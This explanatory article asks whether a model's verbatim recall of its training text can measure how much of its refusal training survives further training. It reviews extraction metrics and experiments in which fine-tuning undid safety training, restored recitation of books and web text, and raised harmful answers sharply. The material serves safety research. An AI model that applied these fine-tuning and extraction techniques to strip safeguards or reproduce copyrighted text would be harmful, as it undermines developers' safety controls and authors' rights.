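# Verbatim recall of training text as a measure of how shallow refusal training is

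## Why might recited text say anything about refusal training?

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, and it memorizes some passages so exactly that it can reproduce them word for word. Companies that turn such models into chat products also train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. The finished products rarely recite books. Further training can both weaken the refusals and bring back the recitation.

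Recited text is easier to score than refusals, so perhaps the amount of training text a model recites could measure how much of its refusal training is left. That depends on what happens to a memorized passage at each stage of training.

### One sentence through four stages of training

The first Harry Potter novel opens with Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, who take pride in being "perfectly normal, thank you very much". In pretraining, the developer trains the model on its text collection to predict each next token from the ones before. This objective rewards the model for predicting "thank" after "perfectly normal", whether the prediction comes from general patterns in English or from memorizing the book. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. According to the Stanford AI Lab, most models with around seven billion parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called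 weights) complete the Dursley sentence exactly. Larger models can reproduce much more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, produced nearly the entire novel when given the first few words of the opening chapter.

Next comes instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on examples of requests paired with good responses, so that it answers people instead of continuing their text. A chat product also wraps each message in a fixed format that marks who is speaking. The model now receives the start of the Dursley sentence as a message from a user, and a sensible reply might be a remark about the book or a question about what the user wants to know.

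Safety training then pushes the model towards answers that people rate highly under the developer's policies. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline certain requests, mainly harmful ones, but it can also cover recitation. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests, including attempts to extract training data. If a user asks the finished chat model, called the aligned model, to type out the Dursley chapter, it will probably decline politely and offer a summary.

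Later training is any further training of the aligned model, whether by fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by reinforcement learning (training on a reward for good outputs). For example, a publisher might fine-tune the model to draft fiction. The model may then recite the sentence about the Dursleys again, even if the new examples never mention them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on one novelist's books restored the recitation of books by other authors. Harry Potter was not among the 81 books they tested, so the return of the Dursley sentence is only a hypothetical illustration.

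In practice, companies mix and repeat these stages and describe them in different ways, so Nasr and colleagues decline to define "alignment" formally. Outsiders can usually study the finished chat model and sometimes the base model, but almost never the versions in between.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorization", "extraction" and "regurgitation" interchangeably, but the proposed measurement only makes sense if we distinguish them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) does so for a legal audience. Memorization means that training has left a piece of the training text in the model's weights in some form. Extraction is the act of getting the model to output that text. Regurgitation is the word-for-word output itself, whether or not anyone was trying to get it. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe regurgitation as a symptom of memorization.

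The qualifier "in some form" matters because a model has no file with the Dursley chapter in it, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) stress in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*. The weights encode statistical relationships between words, and for a few texts those relationships are so strong that the original wording is a likely output.

When a model recites a long passage of its training text, that is strong evidence that it has memorized the passage. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, which is very high. The chance of getting the whole passage right is still only 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues explain that a model almost never does even that well on a passage of its training text unless it has memorized it. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a sceptical reply from the economist Tyler Cowen, that with a clever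 enough way of reading it, one can find today's *New York Times* on a toothpick. By that reasoning, the prompt might supply the text and the model nothing. This objection is reasonable for short phrases, but the calculation above shows why it fails for long ones.

The extraction rate, the amount of text that a stated procedure gets out of a model, can therefore be zero even when the model has memorized a great deal. Nasr and colleagues use a narrower definition that doesn't allow for this. They count a training passage of at least 50 tokens (roughly 38 words) as memorized if someone could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Suppose no prompt can make the aligned model produce a passage, but the model produces it after fine-tuning. Under the narrower definition, the aligned model had not memorized the passage and the fine-tuned model has, which leaves unexplained how it became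 memorized. Under the broader definition, the aligned model had already memorized the passage, and fine-tuning changed its readiness to output it. The proposed measurement depends on this second account being true.

### Two senses of "shallow"

Researchers often call refusal training shallow, and they mean two different things by it.

Refusal training can be shallow in the sense that a little later training undoes it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta chat model, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six updates to the model's weights raised the share of harmful requests it answered in a standard test from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent. Earlier work they cite found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals.

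In the other sense, the one Qi and colleagues define, safety training is shallow because it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and those openings seem to matter a lot. The base version of the same model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with an apology and "I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. Measurements of how far the aligned model departs from the base model at each position in a reply also suggest that the change is mostly in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on protecting chat models over long conversations, treats this description as established.

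Qi and colleagues think a refusal that depends on the first few tokens of a reply is easy to remove by fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changed those tokens most in their experiments. But such a refusal can still be fairly durable if later training is of the right kind. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that restrains changes to the opening tokens, and the model's refusals survived it better, even though nothing had extended those refusals further into the reply.

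Comparing the text a model recites before and after later training can help measure how durable its refusal training is, but doesn't directly measure where in a reply a refusal occurs. From here on, "shallow" means "undone by a little later training" unless stated otherwise.

### The inference and what it assumes

Laid out in full, the argument for using recitation as a gauge goes like this:

1. The text is in the model's weights. (An observation, for those books that the base model recites at length.)
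2. Safety training stops the text coming out and leaves it in the weights. (Partly an assumption: the drop in recitation is an observation, the cause of the drop is not.)
3. Later training that never touches that text brings it out again. (An observation in some experiments. That the training does this by removing the effect of safety training is an assumption.)
4. So the amount of text that returns shows how much of the safety training was lost. (An assumption.)

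Liu and colleagues make nearly the same argument but don't draw the same conclusion. They say that alignment hides memorization without removing it, and then discuss copyright. Using the amount of recited text to measure how much safety training has been lost requires a further inference. Applying that measure to refusals requires another, because refusal training is only one part of safety training.

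The claim about the weights is the safest, but Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models and found that most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. Anyone using this measure therefore has to start with passages that the base model has been shown to recite. A match is also weaker evidence of memorization than it seems. The Stanford AI Lab describes a model that exactly reproduced a string of medical abbreviations from its training data, but an earlier version, saved before the model was trained on that string, produced it too.

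Safety training also seems likely to leave the text in place. The Stanford researchers tested three "unlearning" methods, designed to delete particular passages from a model, on 90 memorized sequences. Small changes to the prompt drew out 10 to 15 more tokens of the supposedly deleted text. Safety training doesn't aim to delete text, so it would be surprising if it did.

It is much less clear that safety training is what stops the recitation. Liu and colleagues tested the same books on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger Meta model. They measured book coverage, the share of a book's words that appear in matching runs of at least five words. Coverage reached 92 percent in the base model and was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the instruction-tuned one. But that difference reflects everything Meta did to the model in between, including training it to converse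 as well as to refuse, and Nasr and colleagues identify the chat format as a separate obstacle to extraction.

The behaviour of the aligned models raises the same doubt. The chat models that Liu and colleagues studied refuse direct requests for long excerpts from copyrighted books. But in the main test, aligned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was given a plot summary and asked for an excerpt in the author's style, and it complied. For the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, it kept the old house, the retired actresses and the mouse circus, but described them in its own florid sentences. Across all 81 books, it never copied more than 26 words in a row. GPT-4o almost never recited text in this test, but it almost never refused either. If recitation then returns in a test like this one, it isn't obvious that weakened refusals are the cause.

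A similar problem arises with the effect of later training. Researchers can keep the test books out of the new training data, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the model learned the books from that data. It is harder to rule out that the training taught a new habit, such as writing like a published novelist, that leads the model to recite published novels without changing its refusals.

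The conclusion then depends on two assumptions that the earlier argument does not establish. The first is that whatever suppresses recitation also suppresses harmful answers, or at least weakens along with whatever does. Otherwise, a model might recite whole chapters and still refuse harmful requests. The second is that the two weaken in some known proportion. If half of the lost recitation returns, it does not follow that half of the refusal training is gone, or even that "half of the refusal training" has a definite meaning.

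### Why the idea appeals anyway

The proposal rests on many assumptions, but the usual way of testing how well refusals survive has problems too. Researchers normally send the model harmful requests and count the ones it answers. They have to decide which answers count as harmful, and often use another language model to do so, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-4. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that the success rate of such tests varies with the evaluator, the number of attempts, the defences in place and the kind of attacker the test assumes.

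Recited text can be scored without an evaluator, because the right answer is the book's published wording and a short program can check an output against it. Two laboratories using the same matching rule will give the same output the same score. The number of attempts still matters just as much, since a model given a hundred tries at a passage will reproduce more of it than a model given one.

The base model also provides a reference point, which is rare in safety testing. It shows roughly how much text there is to recover, so a researcher can place a retrained model on a scale from the aligned model to the base model. This works only if the developer has released both. GPT-4o's base version is not public, so the upper end of its scale is unknown.

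Finally, recall gives a finer scale than a count of harmful answers. Each request usually contributes a yes or a no to that count, and the test that Qi and colleagues used has 330 requests. A novel has tens of thousands of words, any of which the model may or may not reproduce, so in principle the recall score could register a small loss that a test with a few hundred requests would miss.

These are all advantages in measuring recitation. Ulurmak and Kurban's broader theme is that a safety score can improve while the property it stands for remains uncertain. This applies to precise scores too. The evidence needs to show whether recited text returns to the extent that refusals are lost, across different models and kinds of later training, and whether the two match closely enough to estimate from recitation alone how much refusal training is left.

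## How is the rate of verbatim extraction calculated?

In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 percent of passages chosen at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training. That figure is an average across the collection, and the rate for a single, very famous book can be much higher. The model could reproduce about 96 percent of the text of the first Harry Potter novel, which is also in Books3.

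Besides the unit, an extraction rate depends on the prompt, how long and how close a match must be, and how many tries the model gets. To compare a base model, an aligned model and a retrained one, researchers have to make the same choices for all three. This is hard because some choices suit base models and others suit chat models.

### What the model receives

Researchers can prompt a model with short random snippets and search its output for text from its training data. They don't need to know beforehand what the model was trained on. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) use "extractable memorization" for text that someone can get without that knowledge, and they extracted gigabytes of it from open models. The drawback is that researchers can't control which texts turn up.

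A researcher who has the text can test recall directly by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues correctly. This is called discoverable extraction. Usually the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) are the prompt and the next 50 are the target. The method suits base models better than chat models, which may comment on the passage instead of continuing it.

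The extraction rate depends heavily on the length of the opening. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token openings. When they ran the same test on a novel published after the model's training, the score stayed at zero even with the longer openings, except for the copyright notice. So longer openings seem to bring out memorized text and not just make the text easier to guess.

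Liu and colleagues wanted prompts that contained no passages from the books. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, and asked the model under test to write the excerpt from the summary. Summaries that long still reveal a lot, on average 57 percent of an excerpt's proper nouns and about a fifth of its content words. They checked whether fuller summaries led to longer recitations and found almost no correlation. The check used only the longest match for each excerpt, so the result is somewhat reassuring about long matches but not very informative about short ones.

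A prompt can also contain the whole answer. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to repeat 3,000 passages from that data and 3,000 it had never seen. The model reproduced both kinds at the same rate, so the score on such a test reflects how well the model follows instructions, not memory.

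### How long a match must be

The usual minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). A minimum is needed because short matches happen by chance. If a model had an even chance of matching a book at each word, it would match five words in a row one time in 32, ten words one time in 1,024, and 37 words about one time in 137 billion. Real words vary a lot in how predictable they are, and the end of a stock phrase is almost certain once the phrase has begun, but a long passage nearly always contains several words that are hard to guess.

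Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training had ended. They gave the model the opening of each passage and checked whether it continued the text exactly.

When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model correctly continued 7.54 percent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was 1.84 percent, so chance could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. At 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single passage, which turned out not to be new to the model. The longer minimum therefore cut the extraction rate to about a tenth, but almost all the remaining matches came from memory.

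Under the 50-token convention, aligned GPT-4o scores zero, because it never copied more than 26 words in a row from the books that Liu and colleagues tested. If two aligned models both score zero, their scores don't show which is closer to reciting. Liu and colleagues set their minimum at five words, and by that measure GPT-4o reproduced 7.36 percent of the average book. Cooper argues that five words are too few to show memorization.

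### Exact or near-exact matches

The strictest rule counts only exact matches, so a model that writes "Mom" where the British edition has "Mum" fails the whole passage, even if everything else is right.

A looser rule allows a small number of differences, commonly counted in one of two ways. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the two texts differ. It works well for substitutions, but one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, so nearly every later position counts as an error. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so an extra word adds only the edits needed to remove it.

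Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that counting near-exact matches raised the extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia from 1.42 to 2.57 percent of passages. The change can be much larger for individual passages. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 produced the exact continuation 14.3 percent of the time. Including two slightly different versions raised the total to at least 35.8 percent, and one of those two was the model's most likely output. For a few passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 85 percent.

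The total is hard to compute because there are so many near misses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore search only the most probable continuations, which gives a lower bound on the total.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models recite their alignment data, meaning the examples developers use to teach instruction following, safety, mathematics and similar skills. They sampled text from OLMo 2 13B and searched OLMo's published training examples for the closest match, scoring similarity with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They conclude that comparing strings of characters undercounts the recited data by at least a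 factor of ten.

In one of the researchers' examples, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its correct answer and working, but changed the incorrect options. The similarity based on Levenshtein distance was 0.699 out of 1, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. The embedding score was 0.986, above the cut-off of 0.95 that they chose after looking at samples. Most people would also consider the two texts a match.

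Embeddings are still not a good way to score the recitation of books. Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether a competitor could recover the useful content of a company's training data, and a faithful rewording serves that purpose as well as the original. A measure of verbatim recall has to distinguish the two. An embedding model might well give a high score to GPT-4o's rewriting of the opening of *Coraline*, which kept the story but hardly any of the wording. Allowing a few edits in a long passage seems a better compromise.

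The texts also differ in when the model learned them. It learned its alignment data after pretraining, so reciting that data is not a sign that the effects of alignment have worn off.

### How many tries the model gets

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It gives the same output every time, so each passage is either extracted or not.

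*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how greedy decoding can miss text that a model is able to reproduce. Pythia 12B, an open model, continued one passage correctly for 36 tokens. The next correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding took another and never returned to the original text. When the model instead drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, with likelier tokens drawn more often, it produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time.

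Probabilistic extraction, the method that they propose, records this probability instead of a pass or fail. No sampling is necessary if the researcher can see the model's token probabilities. One feeds the model the passage, reads off the probability of each correct token and multiplies them together. Call the result p. A single sample misses the passage with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

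1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each sample has a 1 percent chance of reproducing the passage (p = 0.01), the probability that a hundred samples contain it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A hundred samples contain the passage once on average, but some sets contain it more than once and others not at all. It takes about 300 samples to be 95 percent sure of seeing it.

The number of samples can change how effective safety training looks. Suppose p for some passage is 0.1 in the base model and 0.001 in the aligned model. With one sample each, the rates are 10 percent and 0.1 percent, and safety training seems to have suppressed recitation a hundredfold. With a thousand samples each, the base model is practically certain to produce the passage at least once and the aligned model has a 63 percent chance of doing so, which makes the same training look weak.

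An average extraction rate at one sample also can't be converted into a rate at a hundred samples. If every passage has a probability p of 0.01 of being reproduced in one sample, a hundred samples recover about 63 percent of the passages. If half the passages have a p of 0.02 and the rest have a p of zero, the average is the same, but a hundred samples recover only about 43 percent. A study that reports only the one-sample rate therefore can't be compared directly with a study that reports only the hundred-sample rate.

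These effects were large in experiments by Hayes and colleagues, who tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the emails, while sampling could extract at most 9.04 percent, however many tries it had. But when the researchers required 99.9 percent certainty of success, sampling needed more than 169 tries to match the greedy rate.

The choice of rule also changed which model had the higher extraction rate. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries. This is a worse problem for a proposed gauge than a rise in all scores, because the choice of rule could also reverse a comparison between an aligned model and its retrained version.

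More tries also increase the chance of a lucky match, though the risk seems small for 50-token targets. Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen in training. For 0.3 percent of these emails, the model had at least a 90 percent chance of producing the target within 500,000 tries, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. There is no reason to expect lucky matches to be as rare with five-word targets.

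The researcher still has to choose the smallest p that counts as extraction. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues required at least 0.1 percent, or about one success in a thousand tries. The later work by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues sets a threshold for each book based on how high the model scores on a newer book by the same author, which it can't have memorized. For Llama 3.1 70B these thresholds were between 10^−27 and 10^−21. By this test the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries. The model tested was a base model with no safety training, so even the base model's extraction rate, which is the top of the proposed scale, can be far lower than the share of text the model has memorized.

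### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 prompts and gets back a 1,000-token output for each. Three of the outputs contain a 50-token passage from a particular book, which is 100,000 tokens long.

- As a share of prompts, the rate is 3 percent.
- As a share of output tokens it is 150 out of 100,000, or 0.15 percent.
- As a share of the book it is also 0.15 percent if the three passages are different. If they are the same passage, it is 0.05 percent.

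Repetition raises the first two figures but does not change the third, so a model that repeatedly recites one famous paragraph can score well across prompts while reproducing little of the book.

The most important measure for the fine-tuning experiments is book memorization coverage, or book coverage for short. It is written bmc@k, where k is the minimum number of words in a match. Liu and colleagues set k to five and calculate book coverage as follows.

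1. Take one excerpt's summary as the prompt and sample 100 outputs.
2. In each output, find every run of at least k words that also appears in the book. The run may come from anywhere in the book.
3. Remove from each run any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt. Keep what is left only if it still has at least k words in a row.
4. Mark those words in the book as covered.
5. Do the same for every excerpt, and divide the number of covered words by the length of the book.

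Here is an invented 30-word book as an example: "Marta locked the shop at six and walked home along the canal. The old lamps were lit, and nobody had fed the swans since the first snow of the year." The summary in the prompt is: "After closing, Marta walked home along the canal, where the swans were hungry in the snow." To keep the example short, the model gets only four tries.

| Output | Run shared with the book | After removing words shared with the prompt | Newly covered words |
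|---|---|---|---|
| She locked the shop at six and walked home along the canal, thinking of supper. | "locked the shop at six and walked home along the canal" (11 words) | "locked the shop at six and" (6 words) | 6 |
| Under the bridge, nobody had fed the swans since morning. | "nobody had fed the swans since" (6 words) | unchanged | 6 |
| The old lamps were dim, and the street was empty. | "The old lamps were" (4 words, too short) | nothing | 0 |
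| The baker's boy had fed the swans since the first snow. | "had fed the swans since the first snow" (8 words) | unchanged | 3 |

In the first output, "walked home along the canal" is also in the prompt, so the algorithm removes it. In the last output, five of the eight words were already covered, so they aren't counted again. That leaves 15 of 30 words covered, so bmc@5 is 50 percent. With a minimum of seven words, only the last run would count, and the score would be 27 percent. With the 50-token convention, it would be zero.

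In this example, the removal step leaves "swans" and "snow" in place. Both words are in the prompt, but not as part of a five-word stretch that the book shares, so they still count towards coverage. The second and fourth outputs together cover nine words in a row, from "nobody" to "snow", although neither output contains all nine. Because longer matches carry more weight in law, Liu and colleagues also report the longest run in any single output, without removing anything. In this example, that run is 11 words long.

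Cooper points out that a book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times as much text as the book. He also notes that if a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six occurrences count as covered, even if the model produced the phrase only once. The program splits text at punctuation, so it counts "don't" as two words.

Cooper and colleagues use a book-level measure called extraction coverage, which also pools many small pieces. They slide a window of 100 tokens through the book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of each window and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage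 of the first Harry Potter novel is 91 percent at a threshold of 1 percent, 75 percent at 10 percent and 43 percent at 50 percent.

A coverage of 80 percent therefore means something very different under each measure. In extraction coverage, every piece is at least 50 tokens long and continues text from the book. In bmc@5, a piece may be only five words long and come from any of thousands of outputs. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached a bmc@5 of 79.2 percent on *The Hunger Games*, but runs of at least 50 words covered only 43.6 percent of the book. Neither measure shows whether the model would recite the book from beginning to end.

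Extraction coverage protects better against chance matches, but it requires token probabilities and a model that continues text, and Cooper and colleagues applied it only to such models. Liu and colleagues' method sends the model an ordinary writing request and needs only its output, so it works on closed chat products as well as on base models. Most of the models whose refusal training is in question are chat models, and extraction coverage, though more trustworthy, is harder to use on them.

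The table below gives a measured example of what each choice does to the rate.

| Choice | Lower rate | Higher rate | Model and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50-token opening: 12.5% | 800-token opening: nearly 80% | Llama 3.1 70B, *Beloved* |
| Match length | 50 tokens: 0.74% | 10 tokens: 7.54% | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia |
| Closeness | Exact: 1.42% | Near-exact: 2.57% | OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia |
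| Sampling | One greedy output: 1.3% | Unlimited samples: 9.04% | Pythia 2.8B, emails |
| Probability required | 50 percent: 43% | 1 percent: 91% | Llama 3.1 70B, first Harry Potter novel |
| Unit | Random passages from a library: 0.6% | Share of one famous book: 96% | Llama 3.1 70B, Books3 and first Harry Potter novel |

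## What happens to recall when an aligned model is trained further?

In both main experiments, aligned models recited more of their training text after further training, sometimes hundreds of words at a stretch. The size of the increase depended heavily on what the new training examples contained, which is a problem for using it to measure how much safety training was lost.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both experiments. In late 2023 and early 2024, Nasr and colleagues tested the versions of ChatGPT then in use and Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Liu and colleagues published their experiment in 2026, but they tested GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The percentages may not hold for today's models. The general pattern is more likely to hold, because developers still pretrain on huge text collections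 and add chat and safety training afterwards.

### Web text from ChatGPT and Llama 2

Nasr and colleagues prompted the aligned GPT-3.5 with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02 percent of those tokens belonged to a 50-token run that also appeared in a large reference collection of web text. For GPT-3.5-instruct, a sibling model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to converse, the figure was at least 0.85 percent, about 40 times as high. GPT-3.5 may have memorized very little, though that would be odd for such a capable model, since larger models tend to memorize more. Or it may have memorized a lot, and its chat and safety training kept it from reproducing the text. If so, the right kind of further training might make the model reproduce it.

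OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of training text into one of nine terabytes and searched that instead. They counted a run of 50 tokens in the model's output as memorized if it appeared word for word in the collection. This undercounts memorization, because the collection lacks whatever private or licensed text OpenAI used. When they checked a sample of 494 outputs by hand with a web search, they found about twice as many memorized ones as the automatic search had.

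The researchers then prepared two sets of 1,000 training examples. One set came from the Pile, a public collection of documents for training language models. The other consisted of strings that GPT-3.5 had already recited under a different kind of attack. Both sets taught the model to continue a piece of text, as a base model does, instead of holding a conversation. After fine-tuning each model, they gave it about 1,000 random Wikipedia snippets and calculated what share of its output tokens belonged to a 50-token match. They excluded matches with the fine-tuning examples.

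| Model | Version without chat training | Aligned | Fine-tuned on Pile documents | Fine-tuned on recited strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.70% | 0.0% | 0.06% | 0.30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.40% | 0.0% | 0.10% | 0.95% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.11% | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.48% (GPT-3.5-instruct) | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | none tested | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |

The Llama 2 rows are the easiest to interpret because Meta released the base models along with the chat models. The aligned 70B model reproduced no training text. Fine-tuning on the Pile documents restored recall to 3 percent of the base model's level, and fine-tuning on the recited strings restored it to 35 percent. Nasr and colleagues suggest that stronger methods might recover more.

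Some of the small figures rest on very few outputs. The 0.12 percent for the 70B model comes from about four outputs in a thousand that contained any match, compared with none for the aligned model. If fine-tuning had made no difference, all four would have come from the fine-tuned model about one time in sixteen. Across the three sizes of Llama 2 the count is eight to none, which would happen by chance about one time in 256. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all three models received the same snippets. Fine-tuning on the Pile documents probably did bring back some recitation in Llama 2, but the exact amount is unreliable.

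The aligned GPT-3.5 figure rests on equally little evidence, about three outputs, and the earlier run of 50 million tokens gave 0.02 percent instead of 0.08 percent. Fine-tuning on recited strings increased recitation about 210-fold from the 0.08 percent baseline, or more than 800-fold from the 0.02 percent baseline. With a baseline this close to zero, the level after fine-tuning is more informative than the multiple.

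Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a recitation rate of 16.87 percent, which is surprisingly high at almost seven times the rate of GPT-3.5-instruct. If fine-tuning only removed the effect of chat and safety training, recitation should rise to roughly the base model's rate and stop there. OpenAI's actual base model might recite more than GPT-3.5-instruct does, so the result doesn't prove that fine-tuning pushed recitation above the base model's rate. But there is reason to expect that it did, because the recited strings were all text that GPT-3.5 had memorized, and fine-tuning on them taught the model to produce memorized text in particular. Fine-tuning on the same number of Pile documents, most of which it had probably not memorized, led to only a quarter as much recitation. It seems unlikely that the recited strings removed four times as much safety training.

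Llama 2 may have responded less to fine-tuning partly because the strings came from GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 had presumably memorized fewer of them. The fine-tuning methods may also have differed, since OpenAI doesn't disclose its own, so the table can't show whether Meta's safety training was more durable than OpenAI's. An aligned model's score also doesn't predict its score after further fine-tuning. Aligned GPT-4 recited over seven times as much as aligned GPT-3.5, but it recited less than GPT-3.5 after both were fine-tuned on recited strings.

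The text almost certainly came from pretraining. The researchers compared the new outputs with the recited strings they had used for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 reproduced no 50-token runs from them, and GPT-4 reproduced 94 out of 195,382, which were meaningless lists of letter pairs. The snippets don't seem to have cued particular passages either. A typical output began with unremarkable text, and the first memorized run started on average 71 tokens in for GPT-3.5 and 104 tokens in for GPT-4.

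Nasr and colleagues also gave the models the openings of specific documents. Some were strings that GPT-3.5 had recited while it was still aligned, and that had been held back from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 continued more than 75 percent of these correctly for 50 tokens. With excerpts from published books, the figure was about 4 percent for GPT-3.5 and about 6 percent for GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which of those books were in the training data, so the models may never have seen many of the passages they missed. A test on passages known to be memorized is far more sensitive. However, the choice of strings inflated the 75 percent figure, because strings that GPT-3.5 had recited while aligned are probably among the easiest to extract.

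What does all this say about alignment? Less than the word suggests. For their purposes, Nasr and colleagues describe an aligned model by what it should not do, in this case reproduce training data exactly. By that description, a model that recites has lost some of its alignment whatever else it does. The experiment doesn't measure how often the fine-tuned models would have answered a harmful request. The fine-tuning was designed to replace conversation with text completion, and a model could pick up that habit without becoming any readier to help with a crime. (It could also lose both at once. The recitation scores are compatible with either.)

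A filter outside the model can also affect the score. When the researchers tried to recover *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, GPT-3.5's output stopped after a few tokens, apparently because a filter had recognized the text. Fine-tuned GPT-4 had no such filter and reproduced parts of many of the articles. A low score for GPT-3.5 on those articles would reflect OpenAI's filter more than the model's weights.

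### Novels from plot summaries

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write passages of fiction from plot summaries, a task a company might want a model to do. The training data paired summaries with the matching excerpts from novels and other books. They then gave the models summaries from books excluded from the fine-tuning data and measured book coverage with a minimum match of five words.

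The 81 test books are by 47 authors. For 15 of these authors, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the author's other books and tested it on one or two held-out books, 30 in total. For the 51 books by the other 32 authors, they fine-tuned each model only on Haruki Murakami's books. The training sets contained between 329 and 5,736 excerpts.

Aligned GPT-4o averaged 7.36 percent coverage over all 81 books. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24 percent when trained on the same author and 48.54 percent when trained on Murakami.

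Training on a different author probably worked better than training on the same one because the two groups of test books are different. The group tested after training on Murakami includes *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, and coverage was higher for books with more ratings on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70). The choice of Murakami doesn't seem to matter much. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, the coverage of each test book differed from the Murakami result by only about 3 percent on average.

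Results vary enormously between books, which the averages don't show. The examples below give coverage in percent. The last column gives the longest run of words GPT-4o copied in a single output, before and after fine-tuning.

| Book | Fine-tuned on | Aligned GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 | Longest run, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | Murakami | 7.9 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 63.3 | 11 → 394 |
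| *The Hunger Games* | Murakami | 9.8 | 79.2 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 15 → 467 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | Murakami | 6.3 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 | 18 → 425 |
| *Sapiens* | Murakami | 8.5 | 68.1 | 85.1 | 74.4 | 20 → 327 |
| *Human Acts* | Murakami | 6.3 | 25.4 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 13 → 15 |
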